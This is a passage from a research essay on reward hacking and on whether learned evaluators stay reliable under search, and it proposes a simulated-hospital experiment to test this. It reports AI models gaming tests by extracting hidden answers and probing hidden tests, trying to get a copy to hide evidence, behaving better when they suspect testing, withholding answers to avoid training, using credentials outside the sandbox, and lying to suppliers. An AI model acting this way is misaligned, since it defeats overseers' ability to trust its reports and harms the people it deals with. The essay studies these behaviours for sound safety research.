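The results depended heavily on where each round began, and restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy, it didn't recover after overoptimizing, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This suggests that a better evaluator won't always repair a policy that an earlier one has spoiled. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's answers having become too uniform, so it isn't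 evidence for the hidden opposition that Gleave worried about. In his exchange with Greenblatt, Gleave had proposed a similar reset. He suggested training the policy against the current reward model, collecting feedback on the result, then returning the policy to its earlier state and training it again with the corrected model.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, corrected the reward within a single training run. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model on two tasks, replying to patients as a counsellor and writing short stories. Every five steps, another language model read 32 of the latest 512 answers, looked for recurring faults that the reward model seemed to reward, and could add one new penalty. A judge then took half a point off an answer for each penalty that applied to it.

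| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, last step | Stories, best | Stories, last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

On outside benchmarks, the penalties raised the peak score and made the later decline much smaller, but didn't eliminate it. The counselling scores aren't fully independent of the method, because GLM 5.2, which proposed the penalties, also graded the main results.

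The habits were easy to see. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With penalties, the "Okay" habit grew in the same way until a penalty specifically targeted it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't prevent reward hacking that hasn't yet appeared in the policy's answers.

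The review process can also miss rare habits for a while, since it keeps a penalty only if the habit appears in answers to at least two different prompts. If a habit occurs independently in 10% of answers, one review has about an 84% chance of finding enough examples. At 1% of answers, the chance is about 4% for one review and about 80% over the 40 reviews in a 200-step run. Those 40 reviews cover 1,280 answers, which a language model can read quickly, but carrying out 1,280 plans at 103 hours each would take about 132,000 hours.

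The same researchers also tried correcting the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new training pairs from the habits they had found, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test comparisons hardly changed, going from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a policy against the new model, quality again rose and then fell, and the policy picked up mostly new habits. This is the cycle Greenblatt described, but the researchers made only one correction, so the result doesn't show how many would be enough.

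Some methods update the evaluator far more often. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) adjusts the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts, using a simulated person's choices. Earlier methods of this kind eventually collapsed, so frequent feedback alone hadn't kept them stable. *CoRe* (2026) describes a video generator whose reward model is updated five to ten times for each update of the generator. Generated videos scored further and further above real ones when the reward model was fixed, but the gap stayed near zero when it was updated. However, the method trains directly to keep this gap small, and videos with equal scores may still differ in quality.

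Where new feedback is hard to get, developers can try to make better use of the feedback they have. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) repeatedly retrain the reward model on existing labels, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved the final policy without any new labels. The method could suit a hospital that gets one result a year, but reweighting can't reveal what is wrong with a kind of plan that nobody has labelled.

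Updating the evaluator can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that an evaluator and a policy that adapt to each other may settle on a better-hidden form of reward hacking. Corrections remove only the tricks that reviewers recognize, so unrecognized tricks remain.

### One model, three time horizons

A test of a current model shows what can happen to a score when evaluators do notice failures. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time.

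The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts.

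| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Discarding attempts with detected cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Even the lowest could be too high, because undetected cheating would still count as success, or too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

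People who detect a failure learn that a score is wrong, but not what it should have been. To correct the score, METR would need honest attempts at the same tasks. Someone correcting a hospital evaluator would need to find out how a plan would have worked if no referrals had been deleted, which could take another year.

The measurement is weak evidence of how long a learned evaluator would remain reliable during training. METR tested a finished model, and the cheating it describes targeted hidden tests and stored answers. METR also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat, so the rate may differ on other tasks. People also noticed the failures, which is consistent with the argument from repeated correction for errors that people can see.

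METR found the openness of the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, taking it as a sign that OpenAI would also catch more serious problems. It partly credited OpenAI's monitoring and its decision not to train against the model's written reasoning. (OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.) METR could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A fall in detected failures after a correction could therefore mean that the problem is gone or that it is better hidden, and METR says outside testers can't tell which without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

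## Experiments that could settle the disagreement

METR couldn't correct its score for the cheating model because nobody knew how the model would have scored without cheating. Experimenters who build their own environment can record the true result where the agent can't reach it. If they also control the search, they can test the claims of optimists and critics directly.

### What such an experiment needs

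The ground truth has to be hidden from both the agent and the evaluator. In an example from *GroundEval* (2026), an agent reported that a page on a company's internal site had never been created. Two language-model judges that read only the question and the reply scored the answer 0.90 and 0.85. The page existed, and the agent hadn't opened it, so a program with access to the event log scored the answer 0.

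Experimenters must be able to vary search strength and plan length independently, where length means the number of decisions that depend on one another. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from the amount of text a model has to read, and either could cause an evaluator to fail. True results should also arrive late, as they would in the hospital.

Finally, the evaluator has to be accurate on ordinary cases before the search begins, or a failure would only show that the experimenters had picked a bad evaluator. *BabelJudge* (2026) checks this by damaging a correct record of an agent's actions in one of nine known ways, such as inserting a call to a tool that doesn't exist, and asking the evaluator which version is better. Another way is to pair each record with an instruction that it almost satisfies. In *AgentHorizon* (2026), one evaluator called 98.9% of records successful when it couldn't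 see the instruction, whether or not the record matched. An evaluator therefore can't pass this test just by recognizing what a successful record looks like.

In a test of search, the evaluator has to rank plans for the same task well, and a common accuracy check, correlation across all tasks, can hide a failure to do so. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score replies to 5,000 chat prompts. Across all replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. But much of that correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good replies in general. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the best of four replies by GPT-5's scores achieved 21% of the possible gain over a random pick.

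### The nearest studies

Landesberg's study comes close to the experiment needed in one respect, because it measures the actual gain from using a judge to select replies. But it covers only short replies and weak search, and it does not test repeated optimization.

*ParaAgent* (2026) trains an agent on a judge's verdicts. The judge agreed with people on 81% to 89% of verdicts about 100 reference records, depending on the question, and the paper concludes that it provides a reliable reward. But those records didn't come from a policy trained against the judge, so we can't tell from them whether its verdicts stayed accurate during training. The judge in *AgentVidBench* (2026) gave plausible fake records an average score of 0.096 and genuine ones 0.758, with no overlap. That is good evidence of ordinary accuracy, but nobody searched for a fake that would pass, so this judge's accuracy under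 search is also untested.

*Never Stop Thinking* (2026), a study of agents that keep thinking while they talk, includes both training against a judge and an objective measure. Training raised the judge's scores but made the agents speak less. For six of seven models, most of the apparent advantage of continuous thinking disappeared when the judge could no longer see the agent's private reasoning. The study doesn't test long plans or delayed results.

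*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses a frozen judge, and a program determines the true outcome, but the search improves the judge's rubric instead of trying to exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute lists related work among its open problems. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* calls for metrics that reveal when a reward model disagrees with held-out evaluations, and mentions advice on experimental design as a task where feedback arrives only after someone runs the experiment.

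### A worked design

Suppose researchers build a simulated hospital appointments office with a waiting list, a staff rota, a mailbox and several thousand simulated patients. A program tracks the patients' health in a part of the system that neither the agent nor the evaluator can read. Some harms, such as a missed cancer, appear only months later in simulated time.

The researchers write 200 tasks. Half require improvements that the tasks' reference plans achieve, and half require about twice as much, because critics expect hard goals to cause more trouble. Each task has three versions, which take about 8, 40 and 200 dependent steps. The researchers add harmless routine material to the shorter records so that differences in reading difficulty don't distort the comparison.

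A planner writes 256 plans for each version, 153,600 in all, and a separate agent carries them out. The evaluator scores every plan three times, first on its description, then on the outcome predicted by a separate forecasting model, and then on the observed outcome, based on the logs and the waiting list.

Comparing the evaluator's scores for predicted outcomes and for observed outcomes with what happened to the patients helps locate an error. If only the scores for predicted outcomes are wrong, the forecasts are probably at fault. If both sets of scores are wrong, researchers can give the evaluator a true account of what happened to the patients, to see whether it misjudged the facts or never received them.

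Scoring observed outcomes requires running all 153,600 plans, so the runs have to be cheap. In return, the researchers get a true result for every candidate and can estimate the effect of smaller searches from the same pool. Rank the 256 plans by score, and let C(*a*, *b*) be the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The plan in place *k* wins a random draw of *n* plans with probability

C(256 − *k*, *n* − 1) / C(256, *n*)

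With *n* = 4, the top plan wins 1.56% of draws and the second 1.54%. Averaging the plans' true results, weighted by these win rates, uses the whole pool and so gives a much more precise estimate than drawing four plans once. The researchers do this for *n* = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256.

Even best-of-256 applies fairly weak optimization pressure, about 4.5 on Gao and colleagues' scale. The researchers therefore also train three planners against the frozen evaluator, one for each form of score, using other tasks of the same kind. They save copies during training and test each copy on the 200 tasks. They also train a fourth planner on the hidden true results. If the fourth planner also fails to improve, the evaluator isn't the reason the other three made no progress.

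To test the effect of delay, the researchers do another set of training runs in which they update the evaluator with true results that arrive 10, 100 or 1,000 training steps after the planner writes the plans.

### The gap between score and truth

The main graph plots optimization pressure on the horizontal axis and the gap between score and ground truth on the vertical axis. The two need a common scale, so the researchers first take ordinary plans, written without any search, and measure how much the true result improves, on average, for each extra point of score within a task. Call this slope *b*. Then

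gap = *b* × (rise in average score) − (rise in average true result)

Both rises are measured from the ordinary plans to the selected ones. The first term is the gain predicted from the score, and the second is the real gain.

This definition removes the effect of plain noise because the slope already allows for lucky scores. If half of the variance in scores is noise, *b* is half what it would be without noise. When results and noise are normally distributed, the gap then stays at zero however many candidates there are. An error that adds the same amount to every score also cancels out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such an error can't harm best-of-n, because it leaves the ranking unchanged.

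The next table shows what the researchers might see. It assumes a correlation of 0.6 between scores and true results within a task, and measures gains in standard deviations of the true result. In the last two columns, one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Such a plan scores slightly higher than every plan that doesn't, but has a true value of −10. These figures are invented.

| Candidates | Optimization pressure | Predicted gain (also the real gain if errors are only noise) | Real gain with fooling plans | Gap |
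|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 4.5 | 1.7 | −0.9 | 2.6 |

With 200 independent tasks, the experiment would reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 times the standard deviation of the selected plans' true results. Rare disasters would make the average less precise, so the researchers should also report how many selected plans ended in disaster.

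*Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies reward hacking in models trained for legal reasoning, uses a similar measure. It subtracts the scaled rise in true reward from the rise in the evaluator's reward, with the scale fitted over the first tenth of training. This assumes that the two rewards move together at first. Fitting the scale before any search avoids that assumption, which doesn't hold when true reward falls from the start, as it sometimes does. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, true reward can also, in theory, improve steadily or fall and then recover, so an imperfect evaluator doesn't have to produce the rise and fall that critics expect.

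Tied scores need a separate check because they weaken the search. In Landesberg's study, GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and 67% of the pairs were ties. If a tenth of the hospital plans get full marks, best-of-256 nearly always picks at random from that tenth, with a pressure of about 2.3 instead of 4.5. Asking the evaluator to compare plans directly can help. On Landesberg's pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. However, some pairs included a deliberately bad reply, and direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four candidates.

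### When the agent is too weak

A good plan can fail because the agent carrying it out makes a mistake. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any mistake ruins the plan, it completes 92% of 8-step plans, 67% of 40-step plans and 13% of 200-step plans. Even an evaluator that judges plans well would then seem to overrate long ones.

Researchers can measure how often the agent fails to carry out a good plan by giving it their own reference plans, which they know would work if followed. They can also rerun each selected plan with a program that corrects any step the agent gets wrong. The gap between the evaluator's scores and the outcomes of the corrected runs reflects errors about the plan itself, and the difference between the original and corrected runs reflects poor execution.

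Both gaps are worth reporting. Goel and colleagues' training produced research plans that experts found harder to carry out. Failing to account for this difficulty is a real flaw in an evaluator, because even a brilliant plan is of little use to the managers if no available agent or hospital can follow it.

### What each position predicts

| Position | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
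|---|---|---|
| Good judgement carries over to plans | The gap stays near zero up to best-of-256 and small for trained planners, at every length | True results fall while scores rise, even for ordinary goals |
| Search finds the evaluator's mistakes | The gap grows with pressure, and faster for hard goals and long plans | The gap stays near zero for long-trained planners with hard, 200-step goals |
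| The evaluator lacks the facts that matter | Scores for observed outcomes go wrong once the agent can edit records, however good the judge is | Scores stay accurate although planners have found edits that hide harm |
| An agent that wants high scores will fool its grader | A planner that deliberately looks for flaws finds them much sooner than one that doesn't | The deliberate planner finds no overrated plans despite a long search |
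| People can correct the evaluator as they go | Each correction narrows the gap, which stays small until the next one | The gap widens again before true results arrive, or corrections stop helping |

The views in the first row differ in strength. Barnett allowed for odd bugs under extreme optimization, so a gap that appeared only in the last copies of a trained planner would contradict anyone who wants to train a planner that long, but not him. Those who recommend sampling from ordinary good plans claim even less, and perhaps only the results for 4 and 16 candidates would test their view.

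Critics could likewise explain away a flat curve by saying that the search was too weak. To prevent this, both sides should agree in advance on how much training counts as strong search and how large a gap counts as failure. For example, they could agree that the evaluator fails if a trained planner achieves less than half the gain predicted by the evaluator's scores.

Yudkowsky's argument concerns what an agent wants, so it doesn't predict any of these curves.

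### Where to run it

Nobody has to build the hospital simulator from scratch to start. Several existing settings meet some of the requirements.

| Setting | Realism | Cost | Quality of ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | A full year of business, with simulated suppliers and customers | About $100 to $800 per run | An exact cash balance that leaves out misconduct |
| AppWorld | Everyday tasks in simulated applications | Low; dozens of operations per task | Programs check the final state, but only for listed facts |
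| Machine-learning research plans | Real work in one field | From hours of computing to weeks of skilled labour | Measured performance, which can depend on who carries out the plan |
| Past decisions | Real plans and real consequences | Low where good records exist | Real results, but only for plans that somebody carried out |

Vending-Bench 2 has the longest runs. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to Andon Labs. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of $15,515, starting from $500, and GPT-6 Sol follows with $14,428. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, so there is plenty of room to improve.

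A one-year run costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra. At the lower price, 153,600 runs would cost about $16 million. If the researchers left out the score based on observed outcomes, they would only have to run the plans that won on the other two scores. There would be at most 6,000 of these, and running them all would cost about $620,000. The researchers would also need many variants of the business to make 200 tasks. They could draw on other simulators, which according to *AutoVend* (2026) include a supermarket, a cross-border shop and a group of online stores that share a warehouse.

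The cash balance has known exploits. Andon Labs reports that all three new models it tested lied to suppliers. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier what its previous distributor had charged, but lowered each price by about 21%. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. Most owners wouldn't want this, so the balance is a poor ground truth on its own. But the simulator records the true prices, so a program could detect many of the lies and subtract a penalty from the balance without showing it to the evaluator.

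Using language models as suppliers creates a less obvious problem. A strong search might find wording that gets absurd prices from a simulated supplier but would never work on a real one, and this would count as success when runs are scored by balance. The suppliers' random replies also make runs hard to repeat, as *E-Commerce Bench* points out. Suppliers that follow fixed rules make runs repeatable but negotiation less realistic. *CEO-Bench* may be the better choice for studying delayed results, because early cash is a poor predictor of final success there. Claude Fable 5's best run, for example, spent heavily from its initial $1 million before ending with $12.6 million.

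AppWorld gives the cleanest ground truth. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the agent must move a wake-up alarm earlier and switch off the others. In one attempt, the agent only reads the list of alarms and announces that it has finished. This gets no credit because programs check the actual state of the alarms. Researchers could also run these programs after every step to see when an evaluator's score and the true state begin to differ.

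Its two test sets contain 585 tasks, enough for the design. When Ma and colleagues trained models on the programs' results, a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 37% to 79% on the standard set and from 28% to 68% on the harder one. So the control planner, which trains on true results, could probably learn from these tasks. However, the tasks are too short. To get 200 dependent steps, researchers would have to link tasks so that each depended on the one before, and they would also have to delay the results artificially.

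Machine-learning research plans are more realistic because the experiments are actually run. In the study by Si and colleagues, people spent about 100 hours executing each idea, so automated runs are the practical choice for 256 candidates.

Past decisions provide the most realistic outcomes. If 256 hospitals had each tried to shorten their waits and published their plans, an evaluator could score the plans without access to the results, and researchers could draw *n* of them at a time. They would have to adjust for differences between the hospitals and use results published after the evaluator's training data ends, so that the evaluator couldn't have seen them in training. But plans written by a new planner have no historical results, and neither do the plans that managers rejected, which may include the worst ones. Past decisions are therefore most useful for checking that an evaluator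 is accurate on ordinary plans before researchers run a search in another setting.

Testing plans in real businesses would avoid most of these limits, but so far it has produced very little data. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start companies and try to make a profit. In early December 2026, 15 of these businesses had all lost money and had made 12 sales between them, which is too few to distinguish good plans from mediocre ones.

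I would start with linked AppWorld tasks, where researchers can feasibly run every candidate, and then repeat the most important parts with research plans.

### Does a simulator tell us about the world?

A simulator contains only the harms that its designers thought of. If the designers and the evaluator both overlook patients who give up and go elsewhere, a plan that drives patients away gets a high score from the evaluator and a good outcome in the simulator, so the experiment measures no gap between the two. People who didn't build the simulator should therefore read a sample of the winning plans and look for effects that the simulator leaves out.

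This makes a failure in the simulator more informative than a success. Suppose an evaluator ranks ordinary plans well, but strong search finds bad plans that it rates much too highly, even in a simple office whose rules it could learn. There would then be little reason to expect a real hospital to be easier. A success would show only that the evaluator stays accurate under strong search when the world is simple. Repeating the test in a more realistic setting would show whether the gap grows with realism.

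### Models that recognize a test

An agent that knows it is in an experiment may behave better than it would in real use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

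A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly reduce how often it cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a sentence telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment covered one task, and peralice calls the work very tentative. Anthropic's own audit found signs in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts that awareness of being tested shaped a choice. However, cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

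The researchers could run part of the experiment twice, once with a sentence suggesting that the planner is being tested and once without it. If the sentence narrows the gap between the evaluator's scores and real outcomes, the planner is probably holding back when it suspects a test, and the result without the sentence may also understate the gap. They could instead use an older planner that reacts less to signs of a test, though it would probably search less well.

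Training may not solve the problem, because it can reinforce a trick only if the planner tries it. AISI describes a more deliberate version, called exploration hacking, in which a model withholds its best answers so that training won't change it. AISI suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate what an honest search should find. If the trusted model found better-scoring plans than the trained planner did, researchers would have reason to suspect the planner of withholding better plans.

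### What a null result would rule out

A gap that stays near zero would rule out more if the plans for each task had independent flaws. For each plan length, best-of-256 on 200 tasks covers 51,200 plans. If plans the evaluator overrates occurred independently and were always selected, the test would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if they made up more than about one plan in 17,000. But if all the plans for a task share the same flaws, there are only 200 independent cases, and the test can rule out only flaws that affect more than about 1.5% of tasks.

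The trained planners search much harder, but researchers need evidence that they search well. One check is to plant a flaw in a copy of the evaluator, such as giving full marks to any plan that sets up a committee with a particular name. If training against that copy never finds the planted flaw, then failing to find natural flaws in the original is only weak evidence that it has none.

In a stronger check, researchers would use the hidden ground truth to direct the search, rewarding another planner for plans that score highly but turn out badly. Bukharin and colleagues had to use disagreement between two reward models to find such answers, but here a program can supply the true result. Because this planner has an advantage that an ordinary one would lack, finding such plans wouldn't prove that ordinary training goes wrong. If it couldn't find any, that would be the best evidence that the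 evaluator is robust, at least against planners of that ability.

Optimists and critics could still disagree about more capable planners. Running the same search with planners of several sizes would show how the gap between the evaluator's scores and real outcomes changes with size. If the gap were small for every planner but wider for each larger one, critics would have good reason to expect it to keep growing.
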